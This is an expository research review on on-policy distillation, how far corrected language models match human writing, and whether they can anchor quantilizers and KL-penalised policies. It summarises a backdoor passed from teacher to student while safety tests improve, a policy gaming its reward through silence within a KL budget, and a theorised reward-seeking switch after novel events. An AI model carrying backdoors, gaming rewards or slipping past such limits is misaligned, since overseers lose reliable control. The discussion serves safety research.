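An editor of fiction can change almost anything, unlike a translator, who has to follow a source text. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024) hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to improve 1,057 paragraphs of fiction and creative non-fiction, averaging 205 words each. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B had generated the paragraphs. The writers could edit as much as they liked and made 8,035 edits, or about eight per paragraph.

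The editors mostly polished the model's draft. Replacements made up 74% of the edits, deletions 18% and insertions 8%. An automatic similarity measure classed about 70% of the replacements and insertions as keeping the original meaning, though the researchers admit that their cut-off was somewhat arbitrary. The most common reasons for an edit were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), unnecessary explanation (18%) and clichés (17%).

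The writers removed many, but not all, of the models' habits. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for grammatical patterns that were more common in the models' paragraphs than in published ones on the same subjects. One pattern produces phrases such as "a mix of fear and" or "a sense of wonder and". The writers edited such phrases 54% of the time and left nearly half unchanged, even though their job was to find weak writing. A model that imitated the edited paragraphs would probably use the pattern less, but still too often.

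In blind comparisons, writers from the same group generally preferred human-edited paragraphs to model-edited ones, and preferred both to the originals. Nobody wrote a new paragraph from the same instructions, so the comparisons don't show how close the edited paragraphs came to what the writers would have written alone.

Three of the writers also edited the same 50 paragraphs, making an average of 9.4, 6.0 and 6.3 edits per paragraph. All three objected to the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle", but one shortened it to "The numbers stared back", another invented a new image, and the third deleted it. The chance that two such editors would arrive at exactly the same text for a whole paragraph is close to zero, and so is the γ that the contraction theorem could use.

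Disagreement between editors is also useful. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that different edits keep texts from becoming alike. Training on many people's edits at least exposes a model to several ways of replacing a cliché.

### Writing with a model's suggestions

A draft can also influence what a person decides to say. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews experiments in which people who wrote essays with an instruction-trained model produced essays that were more alike. In another experiment it reviews, access to a model's ideas made individual stories better but more similar to each other. An edit cost that scores each text separately doesn't measure this loss of variety across writers.

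Abdulhai and colleagues tested whether using a model also affects the opinions writers express. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them, chosen at random, use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of these 55 used it only for information or advice, or not at all. The others had it write at least 40% of their text.

The heavy users were 69% more likely than people without a model to take a neutral position instead of arguing for or against. Their essays contained about half as many pronouns, which suggests less writing from personal experience. Numerical summaries of their essays' meaning also clustered together. The light users' essays resembled those of people without a model.

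Participants chose how much to use the model, so the comparison between heavy users and the others isn't randomized. People with weak opinions about money may have been more willing to let a model write for them. The experiment on student essays avoids this problem because the models and the students revised the same drafts. All three models moved the essays in a similar direction, while the students' own revisions were smaller and more varied.

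The heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without a model did, but they were about as satisfied with the result. Someone who is satisfied with a text has little reason to edit it, so in Misra and colleagues' framework such an essay would have a low edit cost and count as close to the target, even though its author didn't think it sounded like them.

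## Does correction bring a model back to human behaviour?

Correction would bring a model back to human behaviour if a person labelled every state the model reached and the model learned those labels exactly. The model would then write as that person does, and model-shaped states, which exist because a model wrote part of them, would be as rare as they are in the person's own writing. In practice, most labels come from a teacher model and bring the student closer to the teacher. Distillation doesn't measure whether this also brings the student closer to people.

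### If a person supplied every label

Write Q for the student's probabilities and H for the person's, so that H(c) after some prefix is the chance that the person would continue with token c. For a whole response y, the log of the ratio between student and person is a sum over its tokens:

log [Q(y | x) / H(y | x)] = Σₜ log [Q(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / H(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

Now average both sides over responses the student writes. The left side becomes the reverse KL between whole responses. On the right, hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token, which the student draws from Q. Each term becomes the reverse KL between the two next-token distributions after that prefix. This gives the chain rule for KL:

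KL(Q‖H) = average over student text of Σₜ KL( Q(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ H(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

No term on the right can be negative, so the total is zero only if the student matches the person after every prefix it can write.

Suppose a person asked for Australia's capital writes "Canberra" 99% of the time and "Sydney" 1%, while the student writes them 90% and 10% of the time. Both stop after "Canberra". After "Sydney", the person would add a correction 80% of the time and the student only 20%. The KL is 0.144 on the first word and 0.832 after "Sydney". The student writes "Sydney" only 10% of the time, so the second term adds 0.083, for a total of 0.228. Computing the KL directly over the three possible complete answers gives the same total.

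If the student learns the right probabilities for the first word, the state after "Sydney" becomes ten times rarer and the total reverse KL falls to 0.008. If it learns only how to continue after "Sydney", the total falls to 0.144, and it still writes "Sydney" one time in ten. Behaviour cloning would eventually reach the same perfect match, but it averages over the person's text instead of the student's. The state after "Sydney" accounts for 10% of the forward KL, compared with 37% of the reverse KL, so cloning puts less weight on fixing what the student does there.

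Real training always leaves some error, and the total grows with length. An average KL of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.05 over 50 tokens and 1 over 1,000. By a standard bound, the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.16 for the short text and 0.71 for the long one. A judge shown one text, equally likely to come from either writer, could identify the writer at most 58% of the time at 50 tokens and 85% at 1,000.

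As long as the model makes errors, it will keep reaching states shaped by those errors, and it is unclear what H should be there. The person's own writing contains almost no such prefixes, so someone has to say how the person would continue text they wouldn't have written. Many people given ten pages of a model's confused reasoning would want to start again, but choosing the next token can't remove the text before it. Human edits don't resolve this either, because they usually leave much of the model's draft in place.

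The states a student visits change quickly in training. *Teaching a Moving Student* (2026) recorded prefixes that a student wrote before on-policy distillation and found that, after 40 steps, 99.15% of them had become less likely under the student. Its average KL from the teacher on those prefixes had fallen only from 0.774 to 0.448, so it was leaving its old states well before it had learned what the teacher would do there. But the drop in likelihood isn't evidence that the new states are more human, because text sampled from a model has, on average, a lower log probability under any changed version of that model.

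### When a teacher takes the person's place

Write P for the teacher's probabilities. The log ratio between student and person splits into two parts:

log (Q/H) = log (Q/P) + log (P/H)

Averaging over student text gives

KL(Q‖H) = KL(Q‖P) + average over student text of log [P(y | x) / H(y | x)]

On-policy distillation with reverse KL reduces the first term, which trainers can estimate because both models output probabilities. The second term is large when the teacher assigns the student's text a much higher probability than a person would. Nobody has a formula for H, so training doesn't use it. The second term is an average over the student's text rather than the teacher's, so it can be negative and it changes as the student changes. Once the student matches the teacher exactly, the first term is zero and the second equals KL(P‖H), the teacher's divergence from people.

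Suppose people open an email with "Hi" 60% of the time, "Dear" 35% and "I hope this message finds you well" 5%. The teacher uses these openings 30%, 20% and 50% of the time, respectively. Student A starts at 50%, 30% and 20%, and student B starts at 10%, 10% and 80%.

| | Distance to teacher | Average of log (teacher/person) | Distance to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student A at the start | 0.194 | −0.054 | 0.140 |
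| Student B at the start | 0.197 | 1.717 | 1.914 |
| Either, after matching the teacher | 0 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

Students A and B start almost equally far from the teacher, so their distillation losses look the same. But perfect distillation makes B's emails much more like the emails people write, and makes A's much less like them.

The second term can also go unnoticed when it is confined to a small set of prompts. Song and Zheng describe an attack in which researchers gave a teacher a backdoor, a harmful behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger. A clean student that trained on prompts with the trigger picked up the behaviour but got better at refusing harmful prompts without the trigger, so ordinary safety tests would have shown an improvement. The attack needs both a compromised teacher and poisoned prompts, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens by accident.

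### An experiment with a stand-in for people

*On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) made the missing distance measurable by using a third model, the "oracle", in place of people. The oracle was a 3-billion-parameter model from Google's T5 family that had already learned to follow instructions. A teacher with 800 million parameters and a student with 250 million first trained on a limited set of the oracle's responses. The student then trained to match the teacher's token probabilities when summarising 200,000 news articles, with up to 50 passes through the articles and no further input from the oracle. The researchers tracked the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on held-out articles.

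When the teacher had written one fixed summary per article, the student kept getting closer to the teacher, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Tiapkin and colleagues call this *teacher hacking*, by analogy with models that exploit flaws in a reward. It differs from ordinary overfitting because the student was still getting closer to the teacher on unseen articles. Fixed data also moved the student away from the oracle on translation and instruction-following.

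With fresh summaries for every batch, both distances fell throughout. It made little difference whether the teacher or the student wrote them, so the benefit came from variety rather than from covering the student's own mistakes. Drawing 10% of batches from the student (λ = 0.1 in GKD) stopped the distance from the oracle rising, and drawing 50% removed the problem entirely. Stopping after one to three passes also removed it. Developers who go through a large dataset once or twice probably wouldn't see this effect.

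Even when the student avoids teacher hacking, it doesn't fully match the oracle. In the summarisation plots, its distance from the teacher falls to about 7, while its distance from the oracle never gets much below 17. The oracle is also easier to compare against than a person would be, because it assigns a probability to every token after any prefix, however strange.

Fresh student text can itself cause problems when responses are long. Tiapkin and colleagues' summaries had at most 128 tokens. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mismatch Matters*, studied maths answers that could run to many thousands, and found that the share of responses stuck in a loop rose from 16.8% to 48.4% during on-policy distillation. One response repeated "I hope it is correct" 149 times. As in Fu and colleagues' experiments, the teacher barely penalised these loops. Repeating a phrase sixteen times made the KL between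 student and teacher 63 times smaller. In the split above, the first term is close to zero on such text, while the second is very large because no person would write it.

The chain rule sums KL over tokens, so an average can mislead. Suppose the 500 tokens before a loop have a KL of 0.1 each and the loop adds 10,000 tokens at 0.0004 each. The sum rises from 50 to 54, but the average falls from 0.1 to about 0.005. Trainers who watched only the average would think the student had improved. The location of the disagreement between the two models was more informative. Training on the 20% of positions with the largest mismatch gave 14.6% accuracy, compared with 7.2% for the 60% with the smallest.

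### An earlier version as the teacher

If the teacher is an earlier version of the student, distillation can restore behaviour that later training damaged. Thinking Machines did this with its company assistant, which started as Qwen3-8B. Training on internal documents had made the model worse at following instructions, so the company ran on-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher:

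| Model | Questions about the company | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The 70/30 model after distillation | 41% | 83% |

The student recovered most of the lost behaviour and kept the new knowledge. The choice of prompts probably matters. The teacher's outputs were a good target on chat prompts, but the teacher lacked the information to answer questions about the company, so training the student to match it on those questions might have erased what the student had just learned.

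Training a model to match a fixed teacher is more stable than training it on its own text. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own sampled responses, using ordinary supervised training. Instruction-following got worse at every practical learning rate, even though in expectation this training should change nothing. Any finite batch differs a little from the model's true distribution, so the first update changes the model slightly, and from then on the training text comes from an earlier version of the model. In on-policy distillation, a student identical to its teacher gets a penalty of exactly zero on every token, and if it drifts, the penalties pull it back.

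Distillation returns the model to the behaviour of the original Qwen3-8B, which learned to follow instructions partly through reinforcement learning. The experiment didn't test whether that model's answers resemble what people would write. If the original tended to open emails with "I hope this message finds you well", distillation would restore that too.

### On-policy data and forgetting

Training on a model's own text can also prevent some of the damage in the first place. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, trained models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task and measured what happened to their accuracy on others, including maths and safety tests. They compared supervised training on correct answers by a larger model with reinforcement learning, which uses the model's own attempts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the changes in percentage points were:

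| Trained on | Supervised: this task | Supervised: other tasks | Reinforcement learning: this task | Reinforcement learning: other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | +25.2 | −27.8 | +18.4 | −3.4 |
| General knowledge | +11.1 | −38.5 | +14.6 | +0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | +25.5 | −36.4 | +60.4 | +0.5 |

The penalty that reinforcement learning often includes for moving away from the starting model doesn't seem to explain why it causes little forgetting. Removing the penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction-following. A simpler algorithm that doesn't compare attempts with one another led to less learning but, in most cases, just as little forgetting. The remaining explanation is the source of the training text. Training on correct answers sampled once from the starting model wasn't enough to prevent forgetting, but supervised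 training on answers sampled afresh at the start of each pass mostly was.

Chen, Razin and colleagues illustrate the reason with a model made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task, with the second starting slightly off target. Forward KL, which corresponds to supervised training, takes probability away from the old curve to cover the target. Reverse KL mostly moves the second curve towards the target and leaves the old one alone. When the model has only one curve, reverse KL forgets slightly more than forward KL.

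This looks like good news for on-policy distillation, but who supplies the labels still matters. In *OPDArena* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), students trained on their own answers to maths problems, each with a different teacher. The table gives the changes in percentage points for Qwen3-8B-Base:

| Teacher | Maths | Seven other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Same base model after reinforcement learning | +14.2 | +0.8 |
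| Same base model after supervised training | +13.0 | −4.1 |
| A larger base model, Qwen3-14B | +0.2 | −1.1 |

All three students trained in states they had reached themselves, so the states can't explain the differences. With the larger base model as teacher, the student's predictions changed about as much on the other tests as on maths, although it trained only on maths. With the first teacher, the change on the other tests was only 7% of the change on maths. Xu and colleagues suggest that a teacher from another pretraining run passes on its general preferences, while reinforcement learning on maths leaves a teacher with preferences mostly about maths. They separate these influences by splitting the log ratio between the teacher and the student's base model into a part from pretraining and a part from later training, using the same algebra as above.

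A teacher that changes along with the student is a weaker anchor. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested the self-distillation method of Hübotter and colleagues on a series of tasks. It caused more forgetting than GRPO, and training sometimes collapsed as the student and teacher amplified each other's oddities. They conclude that self-distillation works when the teacher's targets are stable and its token labels are reliable.

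All these experiments measure whether a model keeps its abilities. A model can keep them while writing nothing like a person, so the experiments are evidence about whether it stays close to its starting model, and only indirect evidence about whether it stays close to human behaviour.

### Starting from human text

Another approach has the student write only a little at a time, starting from something a person wrote. The states then stay close to human text, where the teacher should be more reliable. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher predicted the next reference token 78% to 80% of the time after reference text, but only 3% to 6.5% after student text. This gap exaggerates the teacher's unreliability, because once the student has written something different, the reference token may no longer be the right one.

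*PA1-OPD* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the student add only one token of its own at each position in a human-written corpus. The teacher then gives its probabilities for the token after that, so the label depends on the student's token, unlike in scheduled sampling. The student also continues its usual training on the corpus.

They then measured log loss on web pages, books and other text that the student hadn't seen. Log loss on human text equals the forward KL from people to the student plus a constant, so this tests fairly directly whether correction brings a model closer to human writing. The extra labels did bring it closer, by a tiny amount. For a 1-billion-parameter student that continued from an early checkpoint, they lowered the loss by 0.0003, which raises the typical probability of the correct token by 0.03%. Matching the teacher on the corpus text itself had already lowered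 the loss by 0.006. The improvement appeared on all three kinds of text and at every checkpoint, but each version had only one training run. The test also uses human-written prefixes, so it doesn't measure how the student behaves after its own mistakes.

The gain remained without the labels for sampled tokens that matched the corpus, so some of it came from feedback outside human text. Sampling two tokens in sequence helped about as much as sampling two separate single tokens from the same position. Labelling every position roughly doubles the number of states both models must process. Labelling only the 10% of positions where the student's surprisal was highest cuts the extra computation to about a tenth. This selection helped more when training continued from a finished model, but it did worse than no extra labels when training continued from the early checkpoint.

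Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Passive Imitation*, cut maths web pages at points where a small model's next-token predictions were uncertain. A 1.7-billion-parameter student was given up to 1,024 tokens of a page and generated up to 512 more, which a teacher scored. With a 4-billion-parameter teacher, the student's average accuracy on 500 maths problems rose from 18.5% to 30.5%. Ordinary next-token training on the same corpus reduced it to 1.5%, but used a learning rate ten times as high, so the comparison is weak evidence about the two objectives.

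The student also outscored its teacher, which scored 21.3%, and using a 14-billion-parameter teacher that scored 68.6% didn't produce a better student. With that larger teacher, nearly all of the gain came in the first 100 of 1,132 steps, so some of that gain may come from learning to give a final answer in the format that the grading software accepts. Zheng and colleagues didn't measure whether the student's writing became more like the web pages. The method also took a lot of computation. It needed a scan of a billion tokens to find the cutting points, then 435,049 student continuations, or up to 223 million generated tokens, all of which the teacher had to score.

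Short continuations also leave out the states where drift is worst. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) trains on only the opening part of each response to save computation. It warns that behaviour that tends to come late in a response, such as refusals and self-correction, may get too little training, and recommends lengthening the trained part over time. With only 512 tokens after a human passage, the student is never trained on states 5,000 tokens into its own reasoning. A longer continuation would cover those states, but by then little of the text would be human.

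### Can a teacher carry human judgement further?

The teacher may be the best available guide to human behaviour, even though it also seems to move the student away from it. We have no corpus of what people would write after 5,000 tokens of a model's reasoning. But if a teacher was trained on a great deal of human text, and then on human feedback, its training data at least included examples of people noticing errors, changing their minds and answering muddled questions. If it learned how people do these things, its labels may reflect human judgement even in states where no human data exist.

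The experiments above offer some support. In Tiapkin and colleagues' second stage, the student learned only from a teacher that had learned from limited oracle data. When trained with fresh text, the student still moved closer to the oracle on articles it hadn't seen. Wu, Yang and colleagues added labels from a model for states that weren't in the corpus, which slightly improved the student's predictions of human text.

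Human examples can also guide the teacher directly. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses a model with an expert's demonstration in its context as the teacher for a copy without the demonstration. The student writes its own answer, and the teacher labels every token of it. Students trained this way learned new tasks better than those trained to imitate the demonstrations, and forgot much less. If a person wrote the demonstration, their choices influence the labels in states they never visited.

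It is uncertain how far this extends. Teachers are less accurate after a student's mistakes. Ma and colleagues trained a teacher to be more accurate after such mistakes, but they rewarded it for correct final answers. A correct answer is good evidence of competence, but a person might have reached it differently or stopped to ask a question. Training on human feedback can also move a teacher away from how people write, since people may reward answers they would not have written.

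A modest amount of human data could settle the question for a particular student and teacher. People would continue a sample of the student's unfinished texts, and trainers would compare the probabilities that the two models gave to each person's next token. Averaged over people's choices,

log P(c) − log Q(c) = KL(H‖Q) − KL(H‖P)

The unknown part of H cancels out, so a positive average means the teacher is closer to people than the student is in those states. For the email openings, the average would be −0.40 for student A, which distillation would harm, and +0.88 for student B, which it would help.

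## Can a corrected model stand in for humans as a safe baseline?

Some proposals for limiting AI systems let a system search for outputs that score well, but keep it close to a *base distribution*, a reference policy that designers trust because it behaves much as people do. Even an imperfect resemblance to people could be useful if it kept the system away from the worst behaviour. A language model trained on human text is an obvious candidate for the base. Correction may not make it much safer in that role, because the safety of these proposals depends on the base's rarest outputs, which may hardly change.

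### Choosing from the best few per cent

If a system scores possible plans but the score leaves out some things we care about, the plan with the highest score may be one that exploits a gap in the scoring. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* instead picks at random from the best fraction α of plans drawn from a base distribution. *New paper* (2015), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggests a base that weights each action by how likely a human is to perform it. With α = 1%, we could approximate a quantilizer by sampling 10,000 plans from the base, ranking them by score, and choosing one of the top 100 at random.

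Discarding the other 99% makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely as before. No output can gain more than that, so

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ (1/α) × expected harm under the base

This holds for any measure of harm, including one that nobody has written down. If the base puts 0.1% of its probability on harmful outputs, a quantilizer with α = 1% may produce them up to 10% of the time. It reaches 10% if every harmful output scores in the top 1%. If the base puts 0.001% on them, the limit is 0.1%.

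A small probability of something no human would do therefore matters more than how closely the model resembles people on average. A base could match people exactly, except that it gives 0.1% probability to an action people would take one time in a billion. Its reverse KL from people would be only 0.013. Student A in the email example had about eleven times that divergence, mainly because it overused a stock greeting.

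The guarantee also weakens when a quantilizer makes many separate choices. If it picked each token from the best half of the base's options, the factor for a 50-token text would be 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion, so the selection has to apply to whole plans. *When to use quantilization* explains that the guarantee further assumes the effects missing from the score are harms. If they could also be unlimited benefits, choosing high-scoring actions might lose the benefits that offset the base's harms, and only copying the base exactly would have a guarantee.

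### What correction does to rare outputs

Such small probabilities are hard even to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a base gives harmful outputs no more than 0.001% of the time, evaluators would need about 300,000 samples with no harmful ones. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that sampling can't show that the probability is above zero until a harmful output appears. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that some prompts produce a harmful response only after 10,000 or more attempts. It estimates these probabilities with fewer samples by using importance sampling, which draws rare outputs more often and reweights them.

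Correction can reduce errors that the student makes often enough to appear in training. In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter student learned from a teacher of the same size whose pretraining had included safety. The student came closer to the teacher's resistance to attacks when it trained on its own text than when it trained on the teacher's. Training on the teacher's text could even leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

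Rarer errors get few labels. Thinking Machines' maths run used about 308,000 student responses. A behaviour that occurs in 0.001% of responses would appear in about three of them, and one that occurs in one in a million would probably not appear at all. Using the teacher's full probabilities helps less than one might expect, because the gradient of reverse KL on each token is proportional to the student's probability for it. If the student gives a token 0.001% and the teacher gives it one in a billion, a gradient step of size 1 lowers the token's logit by about 0.00009, while matching the teacher would take a drop of 9.2. Training on common states can also change behaviour in rare ones, and safety training relies on this, but it isn't guaranteed.

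The teacher may have rare errors of its own. *ErrOPD* (2026) found that on-policy distillation can delay the transfer of these errors to the student without preventing it. An error may reach the student late and only in some runs, or immediately if it depends on a decision that the student makes often. In *Imprinting* (2026), students also picked up a teacher's willingness or reluctance to cause harm along with its skills, including under on-policy distillation.

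Correction might also make the remaining harmful outputs worse, though no experiment has tested this argument. A cloned model tends to act erratically in situations the human record doesn't cover, and erratic plans seldom succeed. Teaching the model to act competently there removes this accidental protection. Suppose an uncorrected model starts a harmful plan in 0.1% of its responses and completes 1% of those plans, so 0.001% of its responses end in completed harm. After correction, it starts a harmful plan in only 0.02% of responses but completes half of them, which raises completed harm to 0.01%. Completed harm is then ten times as common even though the model makes fewer errors, and the limit on harm for a quantilizer with α = 1% rises from 0.1% to 1%. A competent plan is also more likely to score in the top 1%, so the actual harm may come closer to the limit.

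Different labels could have the opposite effect. If labellers stop or ask for help when a plan starts to go wrong, the student can learn to do the same. A teacher trained only to reach correct final answers from the student's unfinished work is more likely to continue with the plan.

Trainers can also search for rare bad outputs instead of waiting for them. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), a second model learns to steer sampling towards low-reward outputs, which training then makes less likely. In a proof of concept, this gave a better trade-off between average performance and the probability of bad outputs than other reinforcement-learning methods. The method depends on a reward that scores bad outputs low, whereas the quantilizer's guarantee also covers harms that nobody thought to score.

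### Penalties for leaving the base

Reinforcement learning for language models usually has a softer limit. Trainers maximise

average reward − β · KL(π‖π₀)

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the base, and β is a positive constant. The ideal policy reweights the base in the same way as the target of repeated editing, but by e^(r/β), where r is an output's reward.

A quantilizer limits how much more likely each output can become than under the base model, while a KL penalty limits only an average over outputs. With α = 1%, no output can become more than 100 times as likely, and the quantilizer's KL divergence from the base is ln 100, or about 4.6. If the base model produces harmful outputs 0.1% of the time, the quantilizer can produce them at most 10% of the time. Another policy with the same KL divergence could produce them about 75% of the time.

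On-policy distillation changes what the penalty refers to. In 2023, Agarwal and colleagues combined GKD with a reward by maximising

(1 − w) · (average reward) − w · (average gap from the teacher on student text)

where w sets the strength of distillation. Trainers had normally used the student's starting point as the base, but here the teacher takes that role. The test was on news summaries, with a 250-million-parameter student and a reward from another model that judged whether the article supported the summary. A larger w gave more overlap with reference summaries but a smaller gain in factual consistency. The student's summaries were more consistent with the articles than those of its teacher, which was twelve times larger. They also overlapped more with the references than those of a student tied to its own starting point.

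A good teacher can therefore be a better anchor for quality, but safety depends on the teacher's rare outputs. It also depends on the choice of divergence. Agarwal and colleagues used a generalised Jensen–Shannon divergence, a mixture of two KL terms that stays finite even when the models have no tokens in common. If the student writes only tokens the teacher never would, reverse KL is infinite, but this divergence can't exceed about 0.33 per position at their setting, so a large enough reward could outweigh the penalty.

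Later work reweights the teacher in other ways. The ideal policy in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* (2026) is the teacher's distribution, adjusted to favour outputs with higher reward. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that ordinary on-policy distillation is already reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward is log(P/π₀), where P is the teacher's probability, β is 1, and any model can serve as π₀. They then multiply the reward by λ, which makes the ideal student

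log π = λ log P + (1 − λ) log π₀ + a constant

With λ above 1, the student moves away from π₀ in the same direction as the teacher, but further. In experiments that merged several specialist teachers into one student, this was the only method tested whose student consistently beat all of its teachers. But it also exaggerates unwanted changes. If a bad output is ten times as likely under the teacher as under π₀, λ = 1.5 makes it about 32 times as likely as under π₀, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

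### Why a penalty towards an imitator can fail

The base model is usually trained to imitate people, but a policy that stays close to it can still stray far from what people would do. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, trace part of the problem to the direction of the KL divergence. Suppose a person never takes a certain action, and an imitator gives it a probability of 0.1% but otherwise matches the person. The forward KL from the person to the imitator is only about 0.001, so the imitator looks almost perfect in training. A policy that copies the imitator gets no KL penalty, yet its reverse KL from the person is infinite.

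A policy that seeks reward can behave much worse than one that imitates a person. Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computer program that could have produced the person's actions, giving more weight to shorter ones. One such program acts like the person until some event that has never happened before, and then maximises reward. It fits the data exactly as well as a program that keeps acting like the person, so the imitator can't rule it out.

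If this switch takes 20 extra bits of code, the imitator must give the switching program at least about a millionth of the weight it gives the ordinary one. A policy that waits for the event and then maximises reward therefore adds at most 20 bits of KL divergence (about 14 nats) in total, however long it continues. More human data hardly helps, because simple events that have never happened before will still occur. As the data grows, the complexity of the simplest such event increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit.

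No real model is this ideal imitator, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model trained only to predict text. A policy based on Mixtral played a schoolteacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral itself wrote the pupil's replies. The policy received more reward when the pupil's replies sounded more positive. The experiment capped the policy's total KL from Mixtral at 10 or 20 nats over the 256-token transcript.

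With a budget of 20 nats, the policy learned to output nothing. An empty reply from the pupil counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, which was apparently safer than risking a negative reply. The first few silences used much of the budget, but Mixtral then assigned a high probability to further silence, so continuing used almost none. With 10 nats, the policy was silent only part of the time. GPT-3.5 Turbo, used as a judge, rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time.

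A policy that always did what its base model does one time in 22,026 would have a KL divergence of 10 nats from it. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps saying nothing to a pupil, so the policy was probably further from people than from Mixtral. The total KL is a better guide than the per-token figure of about 0.04 nats, which looks strict, because the teacher was silent at least as often in longer conversations with the same total budget. The theory also requires that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are generally simple, which the experiment didn't test.

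Correction could plausibly increase the penalty for this trick. If labellers showed what a real teacher would write after a silence, the model would no longer predict more silence, and the policy would incur the penalty again at each silent turn. Nobody has tested this. Correction would also protect only the states that someone labelled, and the theorem concerns events that have not happened yet.

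### Asking a person when uncertain

An imitator could instead refuse to guess. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe a learner that asks the person it is imitating, the demonstrator, whenever its plausible models of that person disagree:

1. The learner keeps a set of possible models of the demonstrator and updates its belief in each one after every answer.
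2. At each step, it selects the models it still takes seriously, using a cutoff on how probable they are.
3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives.
4. It acts with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose one model gives a cautious reply a 90% probability and a bold one 10%, while another gives them 70% and 30%. The learner uses the lower probability for each reply, so it writes the cautious one 70% of the time, writes the bold one 10% of the time, and asks the person the other 20%. If any serious model assigns zero probability to the person doing something, the learner never does it on its own.

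As in DAgger, the person answers in states the learner reached. But the learner decides when to ask, the person's action is the one taken, and there are no restarts. In a simulation, the learner chose restaurants for three clients, who would quit if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. Three-eighths of the steps required a choice, and it asked on about 4% of those. No client quit in 20 runs.

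The guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrator. If an event would have been sufficiently unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, it is also unlikely with the learner acting, and the learner asks less and less often. There are several conditions:

- The set of models must contain the demonstrator's true policy.
- The cutoff must be low enough to keep that policy in the serious set, which means estimating in advance how much weight it has.
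- The world must respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it.
- The demonstrator must always be available to answer.

No set of models is likely to contain a real person's exact policy. The bound is also extremely loose. With the simulation's settings, it falls below 100% only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is less than about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The learner did far better than this in practice, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

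The 2024 paper proposes this cautious imitator as the base for a KL penalty. If the true policy stays in the serious set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Any limit on a policy's KL from the imitator then limits its KL from the person at least as strictly. An ordinary imitator can't ensure this. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator for a large language model. Several trained networks could stand in for the serious models, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the networks may all miss the same possibility. The system would also sometimes have to wait for a person, and staying close to human behaviour could keep it from using abilities that people lack.

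Related methods relax some of these requirements. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) let a learner apply a mentor's answers to similar states. They prove that the learner's total shortfall in reward and its number of questions grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are permanent.

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method that uses existing models and needs no human. It draws an output from one of several models at random and is likely to accept it only if enough of the other models give it a similar probability. After R rejected outputs, it returns no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance among the safest s models, where the user chooses s. Suppose one of three models has a hidden flaw and gives a harmful output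 a probability of 10%, while the other two give it one in a million. With s = 2 and R = 10, the method produces that output with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

The method often declines to answer when models word things differently, and the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little. Students distilled from the same teacher would probably overlap more. But they might also share the teacher's rare errors, in which case their agreement would not be evidence that an output was safe.
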